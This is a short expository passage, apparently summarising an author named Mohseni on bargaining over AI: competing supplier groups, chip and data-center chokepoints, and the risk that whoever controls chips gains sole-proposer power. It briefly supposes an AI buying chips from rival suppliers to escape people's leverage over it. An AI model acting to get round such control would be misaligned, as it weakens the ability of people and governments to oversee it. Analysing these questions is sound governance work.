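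This is an example of Mohseni's Proposition 8, the earlier result about identical groups that compete to supply an AI. A group has leverage only if it controls a chokepoint, something the AI cannot get elsewhere. The ten towns could create one by agreeing to bargain together, though each would be tempted to undercut the others slightly.

Some proposals for governing AI depend on a chokepoint of this kind, the supply of advanced chips and data centers. Mohseni notes that whoever controls the chips then has the leverage and may not need much from everyone else. Mohseni compares this to how states that raise little tax revenue from their citizens tend to be less accountable to them.

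The group that controlled the chips could therefore become a sole proposer, making take-it-or-leave-it offers to everyone who needs AI. Rival chip suppliers would reduce the group's power over people, but they would also let the AI buy chips elsewhere. Government control of the chips could keep the leverage over the AI in one place, but people would then need a way to restrain the government.
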